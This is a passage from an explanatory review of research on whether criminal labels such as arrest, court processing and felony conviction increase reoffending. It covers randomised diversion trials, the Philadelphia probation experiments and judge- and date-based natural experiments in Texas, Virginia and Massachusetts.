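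Jacobsen and colleagues did find that labelled pupils lost friends, in a study of rural American schools that Rowan and colleagues summarise. Arrested pupils dropped more of their friends than other pupils did, and their classmates dropped them more often. The effect was weaker when the friends used drugs or broke the law. This is compatible with the Crossroads result, because Jacobsen and colleagues compared arrested pupils with pupils who had not been arrested, whereas all of the Crossroads boys had been arrested. An arrest may be enough to drive friends away, with a court case adding little.

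The main evidence on schooling and work comes from the Rochester study, where Bernburg and Krohn found that official intervention in adolescence was associated with more crime in early adulthood, and that education and employment explained part of the link. Young men with police or court contact were less likely to finish high school. In the London study, Murray and colleagues found that a juvenile conviction predicted worse employment, relationships and mental health up to age 48. Both findings fit Sampson and Laub's account, in which a record shuts people out of conventional opportunities. But a boy who hates school, fights and skips class may be arrested, leave without a diploma and go on offending for the same underlying reason. Controlling for schooling would then shrink the estimated effect of arrest even if the arrest had not caused him to drop out.

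Officials assign the labels in these studies, but families label children too. *Is it a self-fulfilling prophecy?* (Cohen and Silver, 2026) uses data on 2,980 people from a national American survey of people who were young in 1997. It compares young people's expectations of being imprisoned by age 20 with their parents' expectations, and relates both to criminal involvement in early adulthood. Selection is a severe problem here, because a parent who expects prison may simply know the child well. An accurate forecast would be associated with later crime even if it influenced no one.

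### Florida's felons without a felony conviction

Florida law makes it easier to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the punishment that comes with it. When a person pleads guilty to a felony or is found guilty of one, the judge may "withhold adjudication" if the sentence is probation. The person serves probation either way, but without a formal conviction they keep all their civil rights and can truthfully tell an employer that they have no felony conviction.

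Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007), in *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, followed 95,919 people whom Florida courts sentenced to probation for felonies between 2000 and 2002. Judges had withheld the conviction for about 60 percent of them, and 19 percent of the whole sample reoffended, according to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*. People with the formal conviction were significantly more likely to be convicted of another felony within two years than those without it. County characteristics, such as the crime rate, did not affect this link.

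The comparison comes unusually close to isolating the effect of the label "convicted felon". Probation officers supervised both groups, so a simple detection effect is less of a concern than in studies that compare supervised people with unsupervised ones. But the study relies on new convictions, so it may pick up secondary sanctioning, because a prosecutor may press harder against someone who already has a formal conviction.

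Selection is still a serious problem, partly because the law left judges so much discretion. Under the Florida Statutes' *When court may place defendant on probation or into community control* (2000), a judge first had to decide that the defendant was not likely to go on committing crimes. The court could then enter the conviction or withhold it "in its discretion", and the section gave no test for choosing between them. Judges probably withheld it more often for defendants who seemed less likely to reoffend. A judge might notice a steady job, a supportive family in the courtroom or convincing remorse, all of which could predict less crime with or without the label, and some of which would not appear in a state database.

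Judges' choices depended on more than the crime. Bontrager, Bales and Chiricos (2005), in *Race, Ethnicity, Threat and the Labeling of Convicted Felons*, examined 91,477 men on felony probation in Florida and found that judges were less likely to withhold the conviction for Black defendants than for white ones, after controlling for individual differences in the records. The gap was widest for drug offences. Concentrated poverty in a county also reduced Black and Hispanic defendants' chances of having the conviction withheld. Researchers can control for race, but not for factors that judges considered and did not record. With nearly 96,000 people, the difference in reconviction is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a large sample does not remove selection bias. Courts in Texas and Virginia offer a stronger test because timing or the choice of judge decided who got a felony record.

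### Do behaviour and records tell the same story?

When researchers measure both official records and self-reported offending, records tend to rise more, as they did after first arrests in the Chicago and California studies. But self-reports also rise in several panels, including the London men, the American children and the British twins, and a higher chance of being caught cannot explain that. The rise also does not seem to come merely from convicted people becoming more willing to confess. Besemer and colleagues note that the London men did not know researchers were checking their criminal records, and generally admitted to a type of offence before their first conviction for it.

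The evidence is mixed. Huizinga and Henry reviewed the research in 2008 and judged that most of the evidence pointed either to little effect of arrest and punishment or to more delinquency afterwards. Motz and colleagues report that studies using propensity scores have mostly found harm since then, though they also cite several studies using other methods that found deterrence. The findings of harm are less persuasive because unmeasured differences between labelled and unlabelled people usually make a label look more harmful than it is, and they bias nearly all of these studies in that direction.

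### Who is affected more

Sampson and Laub expected labels to hurt disadvantaged people most, because they have fewer ways to recover. The London study seems to support this. Besemer and colleagues found that conviction had no effect on men whose parents had no convictions, but a large effect on men with a convicted parent. The second group contained nine men. Their average number of self-reported offences rose from about 4 in their late teens to about 28 around age 30, while the average fell for convicted men without a convicted parent. The result held after controls for impulsiveness, family poverty and parenting, but two or three very active offenders could produce such a rise in a group that small.

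Larger samples provide some support for this. In the Rochester study, official intervention had a stronger effect on adult crime among African Americans, although its effects on schooling and employment did not differ by race. Motz and colleagues cite work by Morris and Piquero in which arrest increased offending most among youths already at greatest risk. Rowan and colleagues found no racial differences in how court processing affected friendships, but their estimates for each group are too imprecise to rule out fairly large differences.

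Chiricos and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Florida felons, with stronger effects among women, white people and those with no conviction before the age of 30. According to Florida State University, the effect on the odds of reoffending differed by 19 percent between women and men, and by 16 percent between white and minority offenders. Chiricos's explanation is that people with a greater stake in ordinary life have more to lose from the label. A first felony may end a 35-year-old bookkeeper's career, but a man with three earlier convictions is already shut out of most of the jobs that a fourth would cost him.

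Part of the Florida pattern may come from measuring the effect in odds. Suppose a conviction adds 2 percentage points to everyone's chance of reoffending. In a group where 10 percent would have reoffended anyway, this raises the odds by about 23 percent. In a group where 25 percent would have, it raises them by only about 11 percent. Groups with low reoffending rates can therefore seem to be harmed more by a label that adds the same risk for everyone.

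## Experiments that assign official processing or supervision at random

Hidden differences between labelled and unlabelled people could explain at least part of every result so far. Random assignment removes these differences, except those that arise by chance. If a coin toss had decided which of the 10,000 people in the earlier example got the label, each group would have contained about 1,000 of the 2,000 riskier people. Each would also have contained about half of the people with a brother in prison, a steady job or any other unrecorded trait. The raw gap between the groups would then estimate the effect of whatever the coin toss decided.

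These experiments usually assign a label and treatment together. In most of the trials below, chance determined whether a teenager went to court or went home. Going to court brought a formal accusation, hearings, sometimes probation and perhaps more attention from the police. Random assignment can't separate the effects of these parts, and it doesn't remove any detection effect, in which closer monitoring uncovers more offending.

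Some people also don't receive the treatment they were randomly assigned. If court adds 10 percentage points to a teenager's chance of reoffending, but 40 percent of those assigned to diversion go to court anyway, the two groups will differ by only 6 points. Comparing people by what actually happened to them would bring back selection bias, since the teenagers who went to court despite being assigned to diversion are probably the more troublesome ones. Most researchers therefore compare the groups as assigned, which they call an intention-to-treat analysis. This comparison is fair but tends to understate the effect of the treatment itself.

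Most of the trials of court processing were also too small to reliably detect a modest effect on reoffending. A trial needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 45 percent, and few of these trials had more than 500 people in total.

### Sending teenagers to court or keeping them out

Reviewers can partly make up for small trials by pooling them. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, pooled 29 trials reported between 1973 and 2008. The trials assigned 7,304 young people either to formal processing by the juvenile justice system or to an alternative outside it. All but two were American. The alternative was a service such as family counselling in 15 trials, and little more than a talking-to and release in the other 14.

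The review measures effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.15 is roughly the difference between 40 and 47 percent of a group reoffending. In the table, a positive figure means the processed group did worse.

| Outcome | Trials | Pooled effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new recorded offence, first follow-up | 27 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| Any new recorded offence, longest follow-up | 27 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
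| Number of recorded offences | 7 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Seriousness of recorded offences | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| Self-reported offending | 5 | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 |

All five averages are in the direction of harm, and two are statistically significant. But results varied widely between trials, from much worse after processing to much better. Three-quarters of the trials date from before 1990, when juvenile courts and diversion schemes were different from today's.

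Processing can look harmful when the alternative is a good counselling programme, even if court itself has no effect. Processing had an effect of 0.16 compared with diversion to services, but only 0.04 compared with simple release. Neither figure is statistically significant and their intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, the services explain much of the average effect. The release trials are the better test of whether court itself does harm, and they suggest that any average harm is small. Twelve of the 29 trials came from one group at Michigan State University, which had developed its own diversion programme using behavioural contracts and advocates for the child. Those trials averaged 0.20, while the others averaged 0.03.

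Petrosino and colleagues also compared trials by the share of participants with a prior record. Processing did the most harm, with an effect size of about 0.3, in trials where at least a third of the young people had one. This fits the labelling theorists' view that disadvantaged people suffer most from a label. It fits less well with the Florida felony study, which found the strongest effect among people with the cleanest histories.

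In the three trials limited to first-time offenders, processing appeared to reduce offending, with an effect size of 0.31. This is the review's best evidence for deterrence, and deterrence theory could reasonably predict it, since a first court appearance may frighten a 14-year-old who has never seen a judge. But the estimate is not statistically significant, and it uses each trial's earliest follow-up. In one of the trials, 2 of 36 young people who had a hearing were back before the authorities within six months, compared with 9 of 34 who were released. After two years the hearing group was doing worse, with 42 percent back compared with 29 percent of the released group. At the longest follow-up, one of the three trials showed a modest benefit, one no effect and one a modest harm, which average out to about zero. Court may have scared some of these children for a few months, but the trials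 are too small to be sure.

The self-report figure matters most for labelling theory, because closer policing can't produce it. Petrosino and colleagues took it to mean that processed youths really did offend more, but it is the least reliable number in the table. For two Australian trials, the review's appendix lists less self-reported offending in the court groups, but the pooled analysis enters the difference as more offending. Reversing those two entries would move the average slightly to the side of deterrence. A third entry, for an experiment in California, is calculated on the assumption that researchers interviewed everyone in the two groups compared.

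Four Michigan sites provide some further evidence from self-reports, though they did not publish the statistics needed for pooling. After a year, processed youths reported more offending than released youths at all four sites. The scores on the researchers' scale were 31 against 20 in Bay County, for example, and 20 against 16 in Detroit. Court petitions hardly differed, at 30 against 29 percent in Bay County and 34 against 32 percent in Detroit. This reverses the usual pattern, in which records rise more than behaviour. However, the Detroit difference in self-reported offending was not statistically significant, and at four months the processed youths there had reported less offending than the released youths.

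### Klein's experiment: arrests without more offending

The California experiment evaluated a police diversion programme, but its results also bear on the dispute between labelling theory and deterrence. Malcolm Klein and his colleagues at the University of Southern California persuaded a large police department to assign 306 arrested juveniles at random to one of four options. *Recidivism Rates of Diverted Juvenile Offenders* (Lincoln, Teilmann and colleagues, 1977) describes them. Officers were to release the young person outright, refer them to a local counselling agency, refer them to an agency that the programme paid, or petition the juvenile court. A paid agency received $50 for providing at least six sessions and another $150 if the client went six months without a new arrest.

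| | Release | Referral | Paid referral | Court petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people assigned | 81 | 88 | 55 | 82 |
| Rearrested within 6 months | 28% | 32% | 35% | 48% |
| Rearrested within 15 months | 37% | 45% | 58% | 62% |
| Average rearrests at 15 months, adjusted for prior record | 0.85 | 1.31 | 1.95 | 1.91 |
| Average self-reported offences at 15 months | 50 | 47 | 55 | 54 |

Rearrests rose with the severity of the response. This does not support deterrence, and it is weaker evidence for labelling theory than it looks, because the young people's own accounts of what they had done barely differed between the groups. By these figures, police arrested the released youths about once for every 53 offences they admitted to, and the court group about once for every 32. Lincoln and colleagues concluded that the extra arrests came from the authorities noticing more, and that neither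 court nor counselling had changed how the youths behaved. The $150 bonus did not help either. Youths whom police sent to the paid agencies had as many new arrests as those sent to court, even though nobody had petitioned the court about them.

Both sides of this comparison have weaknesses. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers found that some officers were ignoring the random lists, and the court group ended up with too many youths who already had a record. The figures in the table are adjusted for prior record, but they can't be adjusted for any other reasons the officers had for picking those youths. The interviews reached only 115 of the 306 youths, mostly because families had moved. Those interviewed resembled the rest on age, sex, prior record and later arrests. But with only 28 interviews in the release group and 30 in the court group, the researchers could have missed a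 sizeable difference in behaviour. The self-report scale also ranged from minor acts that are illegal only for children to serious offences, so frequent minor acts could have hidden a rise in burglary.

Klein (1986), in *Labeling Theory and Delinquency Policy*, found that the same project supported some of labelling theory's propositions but not others. The experiment supports the claim that officials react differently to people they have already labelled, but provides little evidence that the label changes how those people see themselves or act.

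### Police-led diversion

Later trials and a second Campbell review had similar results with somewhat better data. The review, *Police-initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior* (Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere, 2018), covers only schemes in which the police divert a young person before any charge, for example with a caution. It includes 19 evaluations, 13 of them randomised. Many tested more than one form of diversion, so there were 31 comparisons with ordinary processing.

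Diverted youths had lower odds of reoffending than processed youths (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.63 to 0.95). If half of the processed youths reoffended, about 44 percent of the diverted ones would. The estimate changes little when limited to randomised comparisons in which random assignment was carried out properly and few people dropped out. The ratio is then 0.81, or about 45 percent against 50. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, counts eight comparisons with a statistically significant reduction, 23 with no evidence of an effect and none in which diversion increased offending. Because the trials were so small, a real but modest benefit would produce about this many inconclusive results.

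This review casts further doubt on the idea that court helps young people who are new to offending, because most of its evidence concerns low-risk youths with little or no record, and diversion still had better results than court. It also weakens the idea that services explain the benefit of diversion. Simple cautions worked at least as well as cautions with a referral to services, and in the eight studies that tested both against the same court group, the difference was small and could easily have been chance. If keeping a young person out of court helps even when nothing replaces it, the harm must come from some part of court processing.

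The "something" could still be police attention. For their main estimate, Wilson and colleagues used official records instead of self-reports whenever both were available. They also note that the officers who made later arrests could have known which youths had been to court, although they saw no sign in the reports that this affected arrests. The estimate is therefore ambiguous in the same way as Klein's rearrests. It also doesn't independently confirm the 2010 review, because the two share some trials, including Klein's. One of the shared trials, in New York City, had a lottery problem like the one in California. Police steered youths they considered low-risk towards diversion and riskier ones towards court, which would make diversion look better than it was, and the researchers had to correct for this.

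### Low risk, by computer, in Philadelphia

The court trials involve accusations about past acts, but criminologists in Philadelphia used a lottery to test what to do with people after an algorithm had made a prediction about them.

The city's probation department supervised more than 40,000 people and wanted to free up officers for the most dangerous ones. Statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania built a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on people who began supervision between 2002 and 2004, using their criminal records and other information available at intake. It forecast whether a person would be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sex crime within two years. If more than half of the trees predicted no such charge, the department classified the person as low-risk.

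*Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders* (Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,559 people to ordinary or reduced supervision. Although classed as low-risk, the participants averaged 21 earlier charges, and more than a quarter had at some point been charged with a serious offence. Their average age was 41. Ordinary supervision called for an office visit every month, and reduced supervision for one every six months plus a phone call in between. In practice, people on ordinary supervision saw their officers about 4.5 times a year and those on reduced supervision about 2.4 times, so the trial compared two fairly light regimes.

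After a year, 16 percent of the reduced-supervision group and 15 percent of the ordinary-supervision group had a new criminal charge. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 5. Serious charges were rarer in the reduced-supervision group, at 1.6 percent against 3 percent, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The groups were equally likely to spend time in the city's jails. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, a programme review by the US Justice Department, rates the scheme "Promising". That rating is consistent with finding no effect on crime, because the scheme was meant to save officers' time without adding to the danger.

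The result does not settle the argument between deterrence theory and its rivals. Deterrence theory predicts more crime when supervision is lighter. Sherman's defiance theory predicts less, because people have fewer humiliating visits to resent. The theory that offenders corrupt one another in crowded waiting rooms also predicts less. But fewer visits changed only the severity of the sanction, not the chance that police would catch a new crime, which matters more for deterrence. Barnes and colleagues say that their experiment did not really test any of these theories, and that earlier experiments found that the same sanction reduced crime among some people and increased it among others, depending on their ties to society.

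The trial also did not test the effect of the score itself, because everyone in it had the same score. Officers told people in the reduced group that they were on a low-risk caseload, while nobody told the ordinary group or its officers about the forecast. If being called low-risk encouraged anyone to live up to the label, that effect can't be separated from the effect of fewer visits. Trials in which some judges see a risk score and others do not come closer to testing the score's effect.

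The department did not allow 18 percent of the people randomly assigned to reduced supervision to take part as planned. It moved some of them back to ordinary supervision almost at once, many because a court had ordered drug treatment that officers with about 320 clients each could not monitor. The researchers still counted everyone in that 18 percent as part of the reduced group, so any true difference between the regimes would be a little larger than the one they measured.

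### High risk, and the price of being watched

Institutions usually watch high-risk people more closely. Before the Philadelphia experiments, some evidence suggested that this worked. Barnes and colleagues describe a 1986 study in Georgia, by Erwin, in which the highest-risk probationers reoffended less under intensive supervision than similar people under regular supervision. Among low-risk probationers, 42 percent of those under intensive supervision had a new arrest, compared with 27 percent of those under regular supervision, although the 42 percent was 5 people out of 12. Hanley's 2006 analysis of programmes across the United States found much the same pattern. But Erwin relied on matching, and Hanley grouped people by how much contact they had actually received, so selection could explain part of either result.

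Hyatt and Barnes used random assignment with more than 800 Philadelphia probationers whom the model had forecast to be high-risk. Their results differ by outcome:

- New offences: people under intensive supervision were just as likely to reoffend as the others, and did so about as quickly.
- Probation violations: higher under intensive supervision.
- Absconding, which means dropping out of contact with the probation office: higher.
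- Incarceration: higher.

Intensive supervision made probationers more likely to end up in jail, but no more likely to commit a crime. A researcher who counted only returns to custody would wrongly conclude that supervision makes people more dangerous, while one who counted only new offences would miss the increase in jailing.

Part of this follows from arithmetic. Someone who misses one appointment in ten, at random, has a 72 percent chance of missing at least one in a year of monthly visits. If there are only two visits, the same person's chance is 19 percent. Drug tests and curfews work the same way, since each check is another chance to fail. This is a pure detection effect, because supervision creates the rule as well as detecting the breach. Absconding is harder to interpret. Some of the extra cases may be people who missed visits and lost touch, as they would have done under any regime,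 while others may have run because an officer was pressing them. Running for that reason would be a change in behaviour, as defiance theory predicts.

The extra incarceration also complicates the result on new offences. People in jail can't commit crimes in the community, so intensive supervision should have reduced new offences a little by locking more people up. If the closely watched group spent more days in custody and still reoffended as often, they may have offended at a higher rate on the days they were free.

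## Court cases where timing or the judge decided who got a felony record

Two defendants with similar cases may leave court with different records because prosecutors charged one a week later or because one was assigned a stricter judge. Economists have used these chance differences to estimate the effects of a felony record. This avoids the main weakness of the Florida study of withheld convictions, in which judges chose which defendants to spare a conviction.

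### How a date can stand in for a lottery

A regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of a cut-off. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the cut-off was a date. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, studied people facing their first felony charge there. Many got diversion, which usually meant that they admitted guilt and served supervision that worked just like felony probation. If they completed it, the judge had to dismiss the case, and they could truthfully say they had no felony conviction.

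The courts' use of diversion changed abruptly twice. On 1 September 1994, a new penal code took effect for the lowest-level drug and property felonies. As worded, it removed the threat of prison for defendants who broke a diversion agreement. Prosecutors saw little use in diversion without that threat, and the share of defendants who got it fell by 24 percentage points, from 69 percent. Most of those who missed out were convicted and put on probation instead. In November 2007, voters rejected a bigger county jail by 50.6 to 49.4 percent, after a campaign in which some commentators blamed the courts for overcrowding. The judges and the district attorney faced election the following year. The share getting diversion rose by 18 points, from 49 percent.

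These dates work like a lottery only if nobody could choose which side of them a case fell on. Prosecutors could have hurried favoured cases through in August 1994, because everyone knew the new code was coming. Cases would then have bunched just before the date and thinned out after it. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found about 28 cases a day before the date and about three fewer after it, a difference small enough to be chance. Timing cases around the 2007 vote would have been harder, because hardly anyone expected the measure to fail and courts schedule decisions well ahead. Some courts did respond to the campaign before the vote, so the researchers dropped cases decided between 30 October and 9 November.

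They also compared the age, sex, race and earlier misdemeanours of defendants on the two sides, and found no significant jump in any of these. They found one imbalance: in the 2007 sample, Social Security numbers were missing more often after the vote, because courts were dismissing more cases and often had no number on file for those defendants. This affects only the employment figures, which the researchers matched by Social Security number.

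Suppose that 100 defendants are charged just before a date and 100 similar ones just after it. In each group, 40 would get diversion whether they were charged before or after the date, and 40 would be convicted either way. The outcome depends on the date only for the other 20.

| | Defendants | Reconvicted if charged before | Reconvicted if charged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted on either side | 40 | 12 | 12 |
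| Convicted on either side | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Diverted before, convicted after | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Everyone | 100 | 46 | 52 |

Researchers can't tell which defendants belong to which row. They see that diversion fell from 60 to 40 percent and that reconvictions rose from 46 to 52 percent. But the date changed nothing for 80 of the defendants, so all six extra reconvictions must come from the other 20:

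effect of losing diversion = 6 ÷ 20 = 30 percentage points

The Texas estimate is calculated the same way. After September 1994, the share of defendants with any new conviction within ten years rose by 7.1 points. Dividing that by the 24-point fall in diversion gives an estimated effect of about 30 points, and the full analysis gives 31.

The result is a local effect that covers only those 20 defendants. The table would look the same even if diversion did nothing for the 40 people whom the courts always convict, so we cannot use this method to decide whether to divert them too.

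Division also magnifies mistakes. If a police crackdown began in the same week and caused one extra reconviction per 100 defendants, the estimate would be 5 points too high. The method therefore works only if the date affects defendants solely through diversion, which economists call the exclusion restriction. As a check, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel looked for a jump in reoffending among the county's other felony defendants and found none on either date. They also found no jump for their main groups on the same dates a year earlier or later.

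### What diversion did in Harris County

The table shows ten-year results for the borderline defendants. The "without diversion" figures are also estimates, since nobody can identify these defendants individually.

| | 1994 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Any new conviction, without diversion | 70% | 56% |
| Change with diversion | −31 points | −26 points |
| Number of new convictions, without diversion | 2.1 | 2.3 |
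| Change with diversion | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Average quarterly employment rate, without diversion | 37% | 31% |
| Change with diversion | +18 points | +15 points (not significant) |

In both samples, diversion cut the chance of any new conviction by about 45 percent and total convictions by about 75 percent. In the 1994 sample, it also nearly doubled earnings over the decade, adding about $85,000, and the gains lasted at least 20 years.

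These effects are very large for a change that cost the county almost nothing, and the estimates are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the 31-point fall could be anywhere from 7 to 55 points. The agreement between the two samples is more persuasive than either result alone, because diversion fell in 1994 and rose in 2007. A sudden countywide rise in reoffending could have produced the 1994 result, but the same rise in 2007 would have made diversion look harmful.

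Diversion helped most among the defendants with the highest predicted risk, who were typically young Black men with a misdemeanour record. Sampson and Laub's theory predicts this, but the pattern among Florida's felons was the reverse.

### The record or the threat

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel think diversion reduced crime mainly by sparing people the stigma of a felony conviction. The obvious alternative explanation is deterrence, because a person on diversion who broke the rules could be convicted and sentenced for the original offence. Even shoplifting might then bring a felony record and prison. If that threat reduced crime, avoiding the felony label mattered less.

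The researchers mainly reply that the benefits outlasted the threat. Successful agreements lasted 2.9 years on average, and the gap in convictions kept growing long afterwards. But three years of staying out of trouble around age 20 could be enough for someone to find a steady job and different friends, and the researchers concede that they can't fully rule this out.

They also compared diversion agreements with outright dismissals, which carry no further threat of punishment. The estimates were similar, at 1.2 and 1.1 fewer convictions respectively. But the dismissal estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with almost four fewer convictions or almost two more.

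If diversion helps people by sparing them the stigma of a felony record, it should help little when they already have one. In 2007, diversion rose by 12 percentage points among defendants with a prior felony record, and the estimated effect on their convictions was close to zero. But that estimate could be off by nearly four convictions in either direction, so it can't show that they benefited less than defendants without a record did. The 1994 reform hardly changed how often courts diverted people who already had a record, so it can't test the prediction.

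The best evidence for stigma is the kind of work people found. Employment rose by 70 to 82 percent in industries that rarely employ people with felony convictions, such as retail, finance and health care. In industries that often do, such as construction and food service, it rose by 15 to 28 percent. A suspended sentence might push someone to find a job, but it is hard to see why it would push them towards finance rather than construction. In an experiment by Agan and Starr that the researchers cite, employers who asked about criminal records were 63 percent more likely to call back applicants without a record. The industry figures are imprecise too, but they come from state wage records, which do not depend on whom the police watch.

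The 1994 result may also overstate the effect of felony records, because nearly half of defendants still got diversion after the reform, but without the threat of prison. If that threat had been keeping people out of trouble, they would have offended more once it was gone, and the estimated effect of felony records would have included their extra convictions. The 2007 result does not have this problem, because legislators had restored the threat in 1997.

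All the measures of reoffending come from official records. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel got similar results when they used jail bookings, a rough measure of arrests, and when they counted some court revocations of probation or diversion. This makes it less likely that the results only reflect prosecutors handling diverted people's new offences differently. Police could still have paid more attention to people with felony records.

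### Comparing judges

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are stricter than others. In a judge-assignment design, researchers measure each judge's strictness as the share of their other cases that end in an outcome such as conviction. They leave out the defendant's own case so that its outcome can't affect the measure. As before, they then divide the difference in reoffending by the difference in conviction rates. If a stricter judge convicts 10 more defendants per 100, and 3 more per 100 reoffend, the estimated effect of conviction is a 30 percentage point increase in reoffending.

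In studies that compare judges, the exclusion restriction requires that a judge's strictness affect defendants only through the decision under study. A judge who convicts more people may also give them longer probation or larger fines, and the estimated effect of conviction would then include some of the effect of those penalties.

Comparing judges also requires that a stricter judge would convict anyone whom a more lenient judge would convict. Suppose that, compared with a colleague, a judge convicts 15 more drug defendants but 5 fewer theft defendants, and so 10 more people overall. Suppose also that a conviction adds 20 percentage points to a drug defendant's chance of reoffending and 60 to a theft defendant's. The judge's choices then cause three more drug defendants and three fewer theft defendants to reoffend, so the estimated effect is zero even though conviction raises reoffending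 in both groups. *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions* (Jordan, Karger and Neal, 2022) found similar inconsistency in Chicago, where a number of judges who were relatively harsh on first offenders were relatively lenient on repeat offenders, and vice versa.

Felony cases cause a further difficulty because they can end in dismissal, in conviction without imprisonment, or in imprisonment. Take two judges who each imprison 50 of every 100 defendants:

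| | Dismissed | Convicted, not imprisoned | Imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Judge B | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Judge B might convict 10 people whom Judge A would have let go, without sending any of them to prison. But the totals would be the same if Judge B convicted five of those 10 without prison, imprisoned the other five, and spared prison for five people whom Judge A would have locked up. In that case, comparing the two judges mixes the effect of a conviction with the effect of prison. The prison effects cancel out only if prison, compared with conviction alone, has the same average effect on the five people only Judge B imprisons as on the five only Judge A imprisons.

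### Conviction without prison in Virginia

Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, applied this design to 183,381 felony cases in Virginia. In one court there, a clerk assigns cases by drawing coloured stickers out of a can, and others go by whether the case number is odd or even. About 15 percent of cases ended in dismissal, 30 percent in conviction without imprisonment and 55 percent in prison or jail. Defendants' records and charges predicted well how their cases ended but barely predicted how strict their judge would be, as expected if assignment was close to random.

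The table compares conviction without imprisonment with dismissal, for borderline defendants.

| New felony outcome | Within 1 year, if dismissed | Added by conviction | Within 7 years, if dismissed | Added by conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 15.8% | +10.4 points | 49.4% | +23.5 points |
| Conviction | 13.8% | +13.4 points | 46.0% | +30.0 points |
| Prison or jail sentence | 13.5% | +11.0 points | 52.3% | +21.4 points |

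A conviction therefore raised the chance of a new felony charge within seven years by about half. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is again wide, from 5 to 43 percentage points.

Comparing convicted and dismissed defendants with similar recorded characteristics found a difference of only 1.1 points over seven years. Hidden differences between the groups may have masked the harm of a conviction here, whereas in most of the panel studies they probably exaggerated the harm of a label. Dismissed defendants were not necessarily safer, since 14 percent had a felony conviction from the previous five years, compared with 10 percent of those convicted without imprisonment. Humphries and colleagues point out that cases often collapse because a witness does not appear, and witnesses may be most reluctant to testify against the people most likely to reoffend. It is also possible that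 borderline defendants suffer more from a conviction than the average defendant does.

By contrast, imprisonment reduced new charges, compared with conviction alone, by about 10 points in the first year, when many of those imprisoned were locked up. The researchers found no sign of a difference after that. Over seven years, the estimated effect was a fall of 7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 5.

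The researchers then tested the simple reading of the table above, in which stricter judges only move people from dismissal to conviction. If that reading were right, the people in prison would be the same whichever judge was deciding. But judges who convicted more people while imprisoning the same share had slightly riskier people in prison, so the simple reading is wrong for Virginia and the estimates could be biased. However, a 10-point rise in a judge's conviction rate raised the imprisoned group's predicted one-year reoffending by only 0.1 points. Humphries and colleagues also tried a second method that allows for all three kinds of movement but needs other assumptions about how judges weigh cases. It gave a smaller first-year effect, no longer statistically significant, and almost the same seven-year effect, 24 points.

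This problem can be serious in other settings. *Conviction Incarceration and Policy*, a study of misdemeanour defendants, concludes that the standard judge comparison would greatly overstate how much crime conviction causes among them. It still finds that more lenient decisions on guilt would reduce future crime.

### Changed behaviour or harsher officials?

The Virginia results rely on court records, so they could reflect secondary sanctioning. A prosecutor who sees a past felony conviction may be less willing to reduce a new charge to a misdemeanour, and the case would then count as a new felony.

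Humphries and colleagues looked for signs of each explanation. If a record drives people to crime by keeping them out of work, it should increase crimes that bring in money more than other crimes. The estimates for the two kinds were similar, but too imprecise to settle the question. If officials treat people with a record more harshly at every stage, the effect should grow between the charge and the sentence. The researchers saw some sign of this, but the pattern is uneven. Compared with a dismissal, conviction raised new charges within seven years by 48 percent, new convictions by 65 percent and new prison or jail sentences by only 41 percent. The baseline figures are also noisy, and imply that more dismissed defendants later got a custodial sentence than a felony charge, which is impossible. The researchers conclude that they can't say which explanation matters more.

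The evidence is better for minor offences. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) studied nonviolent misdemeanours, such as trespassing and petty theft, in Suffolk County, Massachusetts (which includes Boston). Prosecutors there rotate between courtrooms, and whoever is on duty decides whether to take a case forward. When a lenient prosecutor dropped a borderline case, the defendant was 29 percentage points less likely to face a new criminal complaint within two years, a fall of 53 percent. For defendants with no earlier record, the fall was 81 percent. For those who already had one, the estimates were too noisy to interpret but pointed to a possible rise in complaints.

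The Colorado Department of Public Safety's *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021), a summary of the research, reports that 74 percent of prosecuted cases ended without a conviction. But prosecution still put the charge in a statewide database that employers could consult under certain conditions. Agan and colleagues think this record caused the harm, and they found no sign that long proceedings or eventual convictions explained the effect. They also found larger effects on arrests over which police have less discretion. If officers had only become more willing to arrest people with a record, the effect should have been concentrated in arrests where they have the most discretion.

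The study's result holds for only about 10 percent of defendants. The prosecutor's name was missing from 67 percent of otherwise suitable cases, though the researchers give good reasons to think the gaps were close to random. They also found that reoffending fell when a new district attorney adopted a presumption against prosecuting these offences, and reported crime did not rise.

The Massachusetts and Virginia studies measure different steps. Everyone in the Virginia comparison had already faced a felony charge, so the 23.5 points are the effect of a conviction on top of a charge. That extra step might matter partly because employer background checks through Virginia's database leave out arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

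### Hiding a record afterwards

If employers' reactions to a record cause much of the harm, hiding the record should undo some of it. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the Virginia researchers suggest diverting more defendants and limiting how long criminal records stay public.

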